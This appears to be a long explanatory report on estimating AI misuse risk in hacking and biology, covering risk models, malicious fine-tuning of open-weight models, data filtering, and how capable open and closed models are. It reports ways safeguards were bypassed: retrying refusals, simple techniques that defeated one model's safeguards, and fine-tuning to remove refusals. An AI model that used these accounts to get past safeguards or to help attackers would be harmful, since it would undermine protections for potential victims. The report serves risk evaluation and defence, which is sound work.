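- *Plausibility* asks whether the system can do it at all. Red-teamers usually look for an answer by trying to make it happen once.
- *Performance* asks how well, how reliably and how cheaply the system does it, compared with other tools. Evidence comes from benchmarks, experiments and cost models.
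- *Observed use* asks whether people actually do it. Evidence comes from companies' monitoring, journalists and databases of incidents.

People often mistake evidence about one stage for evidence about the next. In a 2023 exercise that Goldstein and Sastry discuss, students at MIT got chatbots to suggest four pathogens that might cause a pandemic. This was evidence of plausibility, and it attracted policymakers' attention. But the exercise didn't test whether the students could have found the same information with a search engine, so it couldn't show that the chatbots made much difference.

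A test of performance needs such a comparison. In another study they describe, researchers sent letters from supposed constituents to 7,132 American state legislators, some written by people and some by AI. The legislators answered the AI-written letters only slightly less often, which suggests that someone could use a model to fake public opinion cheaply, but not that anyone was doing so.

Observing how people use a technology can correct mistaken assumptions about who will misuse it and how. Goldstein and Sastry recall that in the 1980s, American officials worried that publishing encryption code would help the Soviet Union break into US networks. The problem that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide. But evidence from observed use is skewed, because people who misuse AI try not to be noticed, and this evidence is available only after the system is in use.

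PPOu works best alongside a numerical model. Analysts can use plausibility tests to choose which attacks to model, performance tests to help estimate the chance of success, and observed use to help estimate the numbers of attackers and attempts. For example, one attacker used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 firewalls, which is a reason to raise the estimated number of attempts per attacker more than the estimated chance of success against a well-defended company.

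### Why no asset has its own share of the risk

Suppose an attack requires planning, execution and infrastructure, and the attacker already has an old model. The chance of success is 0.8 for planning, 0.1 for execution if the planning works, and 0.2 for getting the infrastructure if both of the others work. Multiplying them gives an overall chance of 0.016, or 1.6%. The attacker then gets a better model, a better harness and easier access to infrastructure, in that order:

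| | Planning | Execution | Infrastructure | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.016 |
| Better model | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.019 |
| Better harness as well | 0.95 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.076 |
| Easier infrastructure as well | 0.95 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.228 |

The chance of success has risen by 0.212, but how much each asset contributed depends on the order in which the attacker gets them. In the order used in the table, the last column shows that the model adds 0.003, the harness 0.057 and the infrastructure 0.152. If the attacker gets the harness first, it adds 0.048 (from 0.016 to 0.064), and if the attacker gets it last, it adds 0.171 (from 0.057 to 0.228). The model's contribution varies proportionally more, from 0.003 if it comes first to 0.036 if it comes last.

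Neither figure for the harness is more correct than the other. Most of the increase depends on the attacker having several improvements at once, so it can't be attributed to any one of them. Economists call such assets *complements*, because each is worth more when the others are present.

People can still divide the increase among the assets if they agree on a rule. Murray and colleagues use Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages an asset's contribution over every order in which the assets could be added. Applied directly to the example, this method gives the harness about 0.107, or 50% of the increase. Murray and colleagues take logarithms first, so an asset's contribution depends only on the factor by which it multiplies the chance. The harness multiplies the chance by four in any order, which makes its share 52%.

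Both rules are reasonable ways to assign shares, but neither shows what would happen if someone took the harness away. In the example, losing the better harness would cut the final chance by 75%, losing the easier infrastructure would cut it by 67%, and going back to the old model would cut it by 16%. These cuts add up to 158%, so they can't be shares, but they are more useful than shares to someone deciding which asset to restrict.

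A developer could truthfully report that its new model raises this attacker's chance by only 0.003 without mentioning that the figure assumes a poor harness and scarce infrastructure. An infrastructure supplier could also report a small increase by assuming a poor harness. Any claim about what one asset adds should therefore come with a description of the others.

### What goes wrong when evaluators test one asset at a time?

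An evaluator might start with the old model, the basic harness and scarce infrastructure, and then improve one of them at a time. In the example, improving only the model adds 0.003, only the harness 0.048 and only the infrastructure 0.032. These gains add up to 0.083, less than half of the 0.212 gained by improving all three at once, because each test is accurate but leaves out the effect of combining improvements. In the university network test, switching models likewise made a far larger difference in ARTEMIS than in CyAgent, although the two comparisons used different models.

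Testing every combination works when there are few assets. Three assets with two versions each make eight combinations. Six make 64, which would be expensive to test on a cyber range and impossible in a laboratory trial. Evaluators can run fewer tests by starting with the full set of improvements, then removing one at a time. An evaluator who can't test the infrastructure can use a low and a high estimate for it and report both results.

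Removing one asset at a time works badly, however, when assets are *substitutes*, meaning that one can do the job of another. Suppose a novice working alone has a 10% chance of planning an attack correctly. Either an expert adviser or a strong model raises this to 80%, and both together raise it to 85%. Starting with both, removing either one lowers the chance by only 5 percentage points. An evaluator might conclude that neither matters much, although removing both would lower it by 75 points.

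This is another reason to start with the threat actor. In that example, the model adds 5 points for a group that already has an expert and 70 points for a novice without one. A test with experts could make the model look harmless to a company that mainly worries about novices.

An asset can complement one input and substitute for another. A harness with built-in security knowledge makes a good model more useful and replaces some of the operator's skill. Such a harness can also make up for a weaker model, as Incalmo did. Evaluators should therefore test a harness with both weak and strong models, and with operators of different skill levels.

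Murray and colleagues handle these relationships with three rules for combining the methods an attacker might use at one step:

- *AND* means that the attacker needs every method, so the chances multiply.
- *OR* means that any method is enough and the attacker can try them all.
- *CHOICE* means that any method is enough but the attacker can try only one.

Suppose an attacker has a 30% chance of succeeding at phishing and a 20% chance of exploiting a software flaw, and the two are independent. If getting into the network requires both, the chance of getting in is 6%. If either is enough and the attacker can try both, it is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8), or 44%. If the attacker can try only one, the best chance is 30%. Using the wrong rule could make the estimate about seven times too high or too low, a bigger error than most disagreements over the individual chances would cause.

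The rule also affects how much a defence reduces risk. Blocking phishing stops the attack if the attacker needs both methods, but only lowers the chance of success from 44% to 20% if either method is enough.

### When the stages are not independent

Engineers have long estimated risk by multiplying the probabilities of separate steps. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace the method to a 1975 study of nuclear reactors, which broke a possible disaster into smaller failures and gave each a probability. They doubt that it transfers easily to general-purpose AI systems, because nobody can list everything people might do with such a system, whereas engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail. The EU Code of Practice asks for "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues, who held a workshop with 22 experts, report no agreement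 on what that is.

Measuring each step separately and multiplying the results is a common mistake, because it can underestimate the risk when the same attackers tend to succeed at every step. Suppose that 10% of attackers can complete each of three steps. If success at one step is independent of success at the others, only 0.1% of attackers complete all three. But if the same skilled people succeed every time, 10% do, which is a hundred times as many.

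The multiplication is correct if each number is the chance of completing a step *given that the attacker has completed the earlier ones*. Murray and colleagues ask their experts to estimate the chance of each step given success at the previous one. This accounts for some of the dependence between steps, but their models treat every step as either a success or a failure. A break-in that sets off an alarm counts the same as one that nobody notices, although the alarm makes the rest of the attack harder.

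Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use a similar model to compare companies' capability thresholds and acknowledge that they neglect correlation between stages. For one kind of cyberattack, they also look at how often models complete The Last Ones, the 32-step cyber range. Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. Testing the whole chain is better where possible, because the result already includes any dependence between the steps. But the test covers only the steps in that range, and the attacker also has to choose a victim and collect the money.

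### How much do the experts agree?

Even with the right structure, someone has to estimate the inputs. Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed. Each had to give 50 estimates for the ransomware scenario, with ranges and reasons, then do a second round after a group discussion. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. One expert's figure for AI-assisted attackers was a third of the figure without AI, possibly because the expert had ignored the baseline provided.

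Experts whose estimates were far from the group average were only sometimes less certain. The correlation between an expert's uncertainty and distance from the average varied from 0.08 to 0.8, so a narrow range is weak evidence that an expert knows the answer.

The simulated experts' probability estimates differed from the human experts' by 6% on average. But their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts' estimates. Since the other eight scenarios relied on simulated experts alone, their totals may be far too low. Closer agreement among the simulated experts is only weak evidence of accuracy, because all of them were the same model.

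Small errors also compound. If an expert overestimates each of ten steps by 20%, the product is about six times too high. Splitting an attack into more steps makes each question easier to answer, but it also means a consistent bias is multiplied more times.

### What if the event has never happened?

The most serious harms have the least data. An event with a 10% chance of happening each year has about a 12% chance of not happening in 20 years. Going 20 years without the event is therefore only weak evidence that its annual chance is below 10%, and today's models have existed for a much shorter time.

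A few extreme cases can also dominate an average. In Google DeepMind's expert survey, the average cost of the final stage, in which attackers carry out their objective, was $525,000. Excluding the SolarWinds attack, it was $16,500. One catastrophic case can change an estimate of expected damage just as sharply, so Murray and colleagues suggest modelling the extremes separately. A government may care more about the chance that damage exceeds $1 billion than about the average.

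Cyberattacks happen often enough to provide a baseline, although victims hide many of them and attackers rarely publicise their failures. Anterola and colleagues applied the same method to biological weapons but found too little evidence to set a numerical threshold, so they used the model to identify which evidence was missing. That is more sensible than filling the gaps with guesses and reporting a precise total.

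Cyber tests can be small too. GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten runs, or 20%, but Anterola and colleagues calculate that its true success rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. Any uncertainty in the rest of the risk model will widen the final range.

An assessor should therefore report a range and show which inputs make it wide. In the example with three improvements, suppose the assessor's ranges are 0.9 to 1 for planning, 0.2 to 0.6 for execution and 0.3 to 0.8 for infrastructure. The overall chance is then between 0.054 and 0.48. Both ends are unlikely, because every input would have to be at its extreme. To see which results are common, Murray and colleagues use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer many times draws a random value from each range and calculates the result.

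The ranges also show where more testing would help. Planning is uncertain by a factor of only 1.1, while execution is uncertain by a factor of 3 and infrastructure by about 2.7. Another written test of the model's planning would therefore barely narrow the estimate. Testing execution in a longer run with a better harness, or finding out how many people can get the infrastructure, would narrow it more.

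## What must be assessed before weights are published?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses most of its ways to act on a revised risk estimate. The developer therefore has to assess the model before publication, including both the version it plans to release and the versions other people could make from it.

### What does publication change?

Once weights are published, the developer can no longer enforce safeguards, monitor use or withdraw the model, and people can combine the weights with tools that appear months or years later.

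The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that publishing a model with dangerous capabilities creates a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse. The released version's refusal rate is weak evidence of safety, because an attacker can modify the model to refuse less often. Sometimes an attacker can get past refusals without modifying the model. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a hacking task, AISI only had to retry a few times.

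An assessor needs to know how capable the model becomes once someone has removed its refusals, trained it for a particular kind of harm and given it good tools. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) calls for testing a "reasonable range" of the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify a model. That range depends on the threat actor, since a novice may download a version that somebody else has modified, while a state can pay for months of further training.

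Kimi K3 shows how much further training can add to a model's abilities. Moonshot AI released the model in July 2026 and then trained it much further to make Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as a post-trained version of K3. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks in Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws. By October, a version with the additional training solved 90.5%. Testing K3 as released would not have revealed this increase. The additional training took a lot of computing power, though, so the result is a better guide to what a state or a large company could do with published weights than to what most criminals could.

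The assessment also needs a safety margin for tools built after the model's release. Suppose new harnesses have typically added 15 points to a model's score in the year after its release. Assessors should then treat a model that scores 50% with today's best tools as if it scored 65%. The margin only has to cover the period in which misusers would still choose the model. For a large open-weight model in 2026, that may be a few months, because a better one soon becomes free to download. A small model that runs on a home computer may stay useful for longer.

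### How did OpenAI test gpt-oss?

OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b in August 2025. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the larger model (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). Other developers had mostly reported how often their released models refused unsafe requests.

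Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure and at least $1 million to spend on computing power, who could improve an existing model but not build one like it from scratch. They then played this attacker by training three versions of the model: one to stop refusing, one to be as capable as possible at biology with a web browser, and one to be as capable as possible at hacking with a command line. They call this *malicious fine-tuning*, and they did not release these versions.

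They compared the modified models with o3, a closed OpenAI model. In biology, they also compared them with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" capability threshold in both fields. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat.

| | Biology | Hacking |
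|---|---|---|
| Effect of the modifications | Large on several tests | Small enough to be chance |
| Compared with o3 | One point ahead on one of four internal tests, behind on the rest | Level or behind |
| Compared with open-weight models | Generally ahead, but often by little | Not compared |

One biology test asked for long answers to questions about creating biological threats. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified version beat the experts' score of about 20%. Testing only the released model would have missed this capability. The modified model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though Wallace and colleagues had trained it specifically for that. On four outside tests, run with SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

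Malicious fine-tuning improved hacking performance much less. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and the browser rarely helped. Most failures were general ones, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach too early. On the simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints.

Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would have needed 367 attempts per task to solve 75% of the professional-level capture-the-flag tasks. That many attempts may be practical for a well-funded attacker who has a copy of the target software, but on a live network they would probably expose the attacker.

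OpenAI gave two reasons for releasing gpt-oss. Its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach the High threshold in either field, even after fine-tuning with OpenAI's own training methods. And on most biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored at or near gpt-oss's level, so OpenAI argued that releasing gpt-oss would add little.

The second part is stronger than it looks. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other open-weight models or give them the same tools, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could already do without gpt-oss. The first part is weaker because the agents had only basic tools, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that more elaborate scaffolding might have improved the results. ARTEMIS, a scaffold released after gpt-oss, nearly tripled GPT-5's score on a live network compared with a simpler scaffold, so the omission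 could have been large.

The comparison with o3 is useful for judging capability, because OpenAI had assessed o3 thoroughly. But an open-weight model with the same ability would have been riskier, because OpenAI could monitor how people used o3 and close their accounts.

### Does removing dangerous training data last?

A model trained to refuse still has the knowledge it refuses to share. If the developer removes dangerous material from the training data, the model may never learn it, and an attacker would have to add that knowledge. In principle, this makes data removal one of the few safeguards that can still work after the weights are published.

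OpenAI tried a mild form of this with gpt-oss. It filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved the data from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues then compared the model with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. The two performed similarly on biology tests, so the halving seems to have made little difference. This isn't very surprising, since a fact that appeared ten times in the original data would still appear about five times.

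More thorough filtering has worked better. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues, in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data filtered to remove material related to biological threats. The models knew much less about the subject, with no noticeable loss elsewhere, and resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of the removed material. But they could still use the information when someone supplied it in the prompt or through a search tool. Filtering therefore protects best against a user who doesn't know what to look up, and less well against an agent that can search for itself.

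Hacking is a harder case because so much of it is ordinary programming. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot says it removed cyber-related data from K3.1 Pro's training corpus and practice environments but kept general coding skills. The filtered model solved 81.0% of the tasks in Moonshot's test, while a similar version without these measures solved 90.5%.

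The filtering doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the filtered model still did far better than K3. An attacker can also recover some of the difference by retrying. If every attempt had an independent 81% chance of success, two attempts would succeed 96% of the time. The real figure would be lower because the model will fail some tasks every time, but a 9.5-point reduction still gives little protection to targets that an attacker can reset.

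The filtering may also be easy to undo. K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training, so the filtering may have affected only what the model learned in that later training. Somebody with enough money could train it on hacking tasks again, and material about hacking is much easier to find than material about biological weapons. Moonshot's figures compare two versions that it made itself, so they don't measure how durable the removal is. To measure that, Moonshot would have to fine-tune the filtered model on the missing material and report the cost of getting back to 90.5%.

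Moonshot says it does not want its open releases to extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", but whether a release does so depends on whose models define the frontier. Moonshot may also have had legal reasons for caution. The week before the announcement, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting tools that use AI to find vulnerabilities.

### Marginal risk compared with what?

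Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed the best-known method for judging an open release in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They thought too many studies showed that an open-weight model could help with something harmful but didn't examine what people could already do without one. Their framework has six steps, which the right-hand column applies to a criminal group that might use K3.1 Pro to break into company networks.

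| Step | What an assessor would ask about K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Who would use the model, against which companies, and how? |
| 2. Estimate the existing risk | How often do such groups already succeed without open-weight models? |
| 3. Examine existing defences | How well do updates, monitoring and password controls stop them? |
| 4. Look for evidence of marginal risk | How much more could they do with this model than with other tools, including closed models? |
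| 5. Ask how easily people could defend against the new risk | Could companies use the same model to find their own flaws first? |
| 6. State the uncertainty and assumptions | What would change if someone fine-tuned the model or built a better harness? |

Kapoor and colleagues found that the research available at the time was not good enough to establish the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. The framework's main advantage is that it requires assessors to consider defences and existing tools before deciding that a worrying test score is a reason not to publish. It does not set a limit on acceptable risk, and assessors must choose the baseline in the fourth step themselves.

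The choice of baseline can decide the result. In Moonshot's test, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, the best rival open model it reported, scored 85.7%. The filtered K3.1 Pro scored almost 5 points lower, so it adds nothing compared with DeepSeek's model, but it adds almost 48 points compared with K3, which Moonshot had released three months earlier. Without the filter, K3.1 Pro would have scored just above DeepSeek's model.

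If the baseline is updated with each new rival model, developers can also miss a rise in total risk. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open releases could reach OpenAI's High threshold, or the critical level above it, even if no single release is a clear jump from the last. They therefore advise developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

If an equally capable model is already freely available, withholding another one prevents very little harm and deprives people of whatever the new model does better. This argument holds for a single decision, but it is less convincing when the same few companies keep releasing models and use each release to justify the next. Withholding a model also does more good if it influences other developers, which is hard to predict.

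Developers could avoid the worst of the problem by using a fixed baseline date. A company might compare every release in 2027 with what open-weight models could do on 1 January that year, and publish a running total of the increase. It would also need to set a level of ability above which it will not release weights, even if a rival already has, because publishing the total would not by itself stop the increase.

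The baseline should also be something the threat actor could get. "Absolute frontier" seems to include closed models, and Moonshot says K3.1 Pro remains behind the best of those. A better closed model is of little use to a criminal whom Anthropic or OpenAI would refuse or block, so for that person the relevant comparison is with other models they could download.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

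The lag between closed and open models matters because it gives defenders time to prepare. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Defenders can fix such flaws before a similar model becomes freely available, but they need to know roughly when that will happen.

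AISI measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding which earlier closed model each performed most like. It gave the models five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks and also ran them on its longer cyber ranges. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models from February. On The Last Ones, the 32-step range, it got about as far as a closed model from November 2025. AISI concluded that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

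The true gap in ability may have been a little smaller, because AISI did not try to get the best possible performance from the open-weight models. AISI also treats the ranges as weaker evidence than the short tasks because there were fewer ranges. A model can fail on a range because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track during a long job, and AISI could not tell from the results which was the cause.

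UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) followed in July. CAISI is the American centre that has since become CAISSI. The two institutes gave K3 41 tasks that involved turning known flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine into working attacks, and ten attempts at The Last Ones:

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models, on average |
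|---|---|---|---|
| Score for developing attacks | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Steps completed on The Last Ones | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The 76% figure comes from Shen (2026), *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. In the first test, K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker chooses, while the leading American models reached it on about half the tasks. But K3 completed the whole range once in ten attempts. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from well under 1% to about 45%, so an average of 17 steps could make K3 seem safer than it is. An attacker who can retry needs only one successful run. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

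In September, Fasano and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks without human help, as Mythos Preview could. In their simulated tests, simple techniques bypassed its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in making open models look unsafe, but CAISI had also published an assessment of the model's hacking abilities earlier that month.

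Epoch AI, a research organisation, combined several hacking tests into one index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on the index in October, matched the scores of closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also gives an earlier estimate of a 4-month lag, which is not limited to hacking. The two estimates have different dates and measure different things, so they are only weak evidence that open-weight models lag more in hacking than in other work.

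In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that K3.1 Pro, the model with the filtered training data, was the first open-weight model to match the closed model Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger security than the earlier ones. K3.1 Pro's weights came out in November, about five months after Mythos 5 was released in June, and AISI concluded that the gap between open-weight and closed models had broadly held.

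*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro completed the attack on a small company network called Doing Life in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close but failed. Neither model broke into the Zero Energy network, though GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had. Differences of one run in ten are too small to show which model is better, so it is right to call them "comparable". None of the networks had active defenders.

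AISI tested K3.1 Pro as Moonshot released it, with no need to modify it because the model refused nothing. Testing the unmodified model gives a minimum estimate of what it can do. Nobody has published a test of K3.1 Pro like OpenAI's, with fine-tuning for hacking and the best available harness, although such a test would better measure what the release made possible.

The results suggest that restricting closed models may not keep hacking ability scarce. In June 2026, the American government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos. By November, anyone in the world could download a model that did as well as Mythos 5 on AISI's cyber ranges. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match the abilities of today's best closed models in 2027.

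The timing of an outside test matters as much as its quality. Moonshot offered K3 as a service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes released their first results on 23 July, when Moonshot could still have changed its plans. For K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights was 12 days after the service launched, and AISI's results appeared more than a month after that deadline. Those results can still help defenders, but they came too late to influence the release. A longer period of hosted access would let outsiders test a model while the developer can still decide against publication.

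### Why publish weights at all?

An assessment that ignores the benefits of open weights will make every release look like a mistake. AISI lists several of these benefits. An organisation can run the model without sending its data to the developer, and can adapt it to a particular job. It pays only for computing power, and no company can change or retire the model it depends on. Researchers can examine the weights directly, which some kinds of safety research require, including some of AISI's own.

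Some benefits also reduce the risk of cyberattacks. Moonshot argues that open-weight models help more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Closed services sometimes refuse this work. GPT-5.6 Sol refused most of Kassianik and colleagues' hacking tasks before OpenAI verified their account. A hospital technician testing an old billing system might be refused too. Even Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3's abilities are useful to defenders.

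The benefit to defenders is hard to include in a risk estimate because an attacker can use a flaw the day they find it, while a defender has to write a fix and get people to install it. If a new open-weight model helps both sides find the same flaws, attackers have an advantage until the fixes reach users, which may take years at organisations that rarely update their software.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, argued in early autumn that the world would have been more or less fine if someone had released Mythos as an open-weight model in April. He expected more security incidents, but thought they would continue existing trends at a faster pace. The aftermath of GLM-5.3's release seemed to support his view. He judged that the model had crossed the same threshold as Mythos, and more than a month after its release there was little public evidence that much had changed.

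A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures followed, which some people called "Black October". On 30 October, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that he still largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it. He doubted that "fine" was the right word for a period in which the software industry would have to change how it works at considerable cost. He also gave more credit to the people who had warned, without exaggerating, of a more unstable era. His own view was closer to the idea that open models help balance attack and defence.

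Neither the quiet month nor the busy one is strong evidence about open-weight models. A month is a short time for someone to build an attack, carry it out and be discovered. A disclosure often means that a defender found the flaw first, and both open and closed models can find flaws. Lambert regards the extra work on fixing software as the system working as intended. To settle the argument, investigators would need to record which models attackers used, but attackers who run a model privately leave fewer traces of its use than those who use a commercial service.

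### Which assets still limit misuse?

Once capable weights are published, a cyberattacker can easily get most of the other technical assets. Good harnesses are public, and running a model is cheap, although hosting a large one privately is not. Each of K3.1 Pro's successful attacks on AISI's ranges cost about $42. The model also does much of the work that used to require an expert.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a test of GLM-5.3 on security fixes for the Firefox browser. Mozilla publishes the code for these fixes before users receive the update, and the time between the two is called the *patch gap*. Using about $1,000 of computing power, the model worked out from the published fixes how to attack six recent versions of Firefox. In the worst case, an attacker could have stolen a user's files and saved passwords just by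 getting them to visit a malicious website.

Lambert points out about this experiment that a working attack is only one step. The attacker also has to get people to visit the website during the patch gap, then turn what they steal into money without getting caught. Publishing a model's weights doesn't directly remove these problems of access and infrastructure. A developer can test whether its model makes them easier to overcome, for instance by running the modified version against a network with active defenders. If the model fails only when defenders are present, the defenders' skill is the asset that still limits misuse.

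Publishing weights removes fewer of the barriers to misuse in biology than in hacking, because a misuser still needs a laboratory, materials and some hands-on skill. The results for GLM and Kimi don't apply here, since they come from hacking tests. The developer can no longer count on refusals as a barrier, however. It should assume that a misuser can get the best answers the modified model can give, then consider how many such people have a laboratory and whether DNA suppliers would notice their orders.

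The people who maintain the remaining barriers need time to strengthen them. For example, Mozilla can shorten the patch gap, and a DNA supplier can update its list of sequences. Before setting a release date, a developer could show these maintainers what the modified model can do and ask how long they need.

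## What must be assessed when a model is offered only as a service?

A developer that keeps its weights private can tighten filters or close accounts after release, but it has more to assess than the publisher of an open-weight model. Along with the model, it provides filters, accounts, pricing, fast hardware and often finished tools, and each of these makes misuse harder or easier.

### What does the service add?

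Anyone with a paid plan can use Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. The table draws on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

| What the developer controls | Fable 5.2 as sold |
|---|---|
| Safeguards | Send many questions about hacking and biology to weaker models |
| Account checks | Basic for most customers, stricter for those who want fewer restrictions |
| Usage records | Kept for 30 days by default |
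| Price | $8 per million tokens read, $40 per million written |
| Speed | Up to 2.5 times faster for twice the price |
| Tools and scaffolding | Can work for days and direct more than a thousand subagents |

A service can give a misuser more than the bare weights would, because it comes with good tools and fast hardware, although safeguards, account checks and usage records get in the way. Someone who downloads a trillion-parameter model has to rent a server, install the model and find a harness before using it. A customer of a closed service skips these steps. For example, OpenAI's *Daybreak Red* lists web search, a command line on OpenAI's own machines and control of a computer screen among the tools that come with GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model for security professionals. However, OpenAI doesn't let customers fine-tune the model, which they could do if its weights were open.

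A cost estimate has to account for repeated text, because an agent program sends its growing record back to the model at every step. Suppose an attempt at a hacking task reads 50 million tokens and writes 1 million. At Fable 5.2's standard prices, that costs $440. Anthropic charges only $0.20 per million tokens for text the service has stored from an earlier step, so if 48 million of the 50 million tokens are repeats, the attempt costs about $66. An assessor who used the standard price would estimate nearly seven times the actual cost.

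### Why measure the same model twice?

Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable's strong safeguards allow the company to offer it to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

Assessors need to test both the model without safeguards and the service as sold. The first test estimates what someone who steals the model, an insider or someone who gets past the filters could do, and the second estimates what an ordinary customer could do. Both are needed because safeguards on closed services sometimes fail, and a developer can't know in advance how often.

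Anthropic reported both for the June 2026 versions of these models, and the results differed greatly. In the models' system card, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced threat actors. It scored far higher than an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, on tests of skills such as developing attacks. Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 because its filters detected the hacking tasks and passed them to Opus 4.8.

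The published scores for the November versions are less complete. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives these:

| Test | Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific research by an agent | 74.6% | 75.3% |
| Hacking scenarios | Not given | 76.3% |
| Rediscovering known software flaws | Not given | 89.6% |
| Designing proteins that bind to a target | Not given | 85.1% |

The safeguards lower Fable 5.2's score on ordinary scientific work by less than a point. For the more sensitive tests, the table doesn't show how well the service would perform for an ordinary paying customer. Fable 5.2 usually passes flagged hacking questions to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology questions to Opus 5, so those models' scores are a reasonable first estimate of that performance.

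An assessor can combine the two measurements. Suppose a criminal group has an 8% chance of breaking into a certain company with the service as sold, and a 30% chance with the same model without safeguards. If the group has a 1 in 10 chance of getting the unrestricted version, its overall chance of breaking in is (0.9 × 8%) + (0.1 × 30%), or 10.2%. The 1 in 10 is the hardest of these numbers to estimate, because it depends on the filters, the vetting of customers and the security of the weights.

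Sometimes the test without safeguards settles the matter. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 describes a test of whether the model could run an online influence campaign. The fully trained model refused. A "helpful-only" version, which the company had not trained to refuse, remained well below the ability needed to run such a campaign by itself. The refusals alone would have been much weaker evidence, because they don't show what the model could do if someone got past them.

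### What counts as "without safeguards"?

Closed services usually have at least two layers of safeguards, the refusals trained into the model and the filters around it, and removing one may change very little. OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives vetted security workers fewer restrictions. OpenAI says that its Blue tier removes the filters that screen requests to GPT-5.6 Sol. The Red tier offers GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less and to be better at some hacking tasks. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports how often each version responded to requests for advanced security work:

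| Version | Share of advanced requests answered |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary service | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95% |

An evaluator who only switched off the filters would have seen almost no difference and might have concluded that the model could do little. On capture-the-flag tasks, by contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol went from refusing most of the work to solving most of it once Kassianik and colleagues passed one of OpenAI's verification checks. The effect of passing a check seems to depend heavily on the type of request, so evaluators should say exactly which safeguards they removed.

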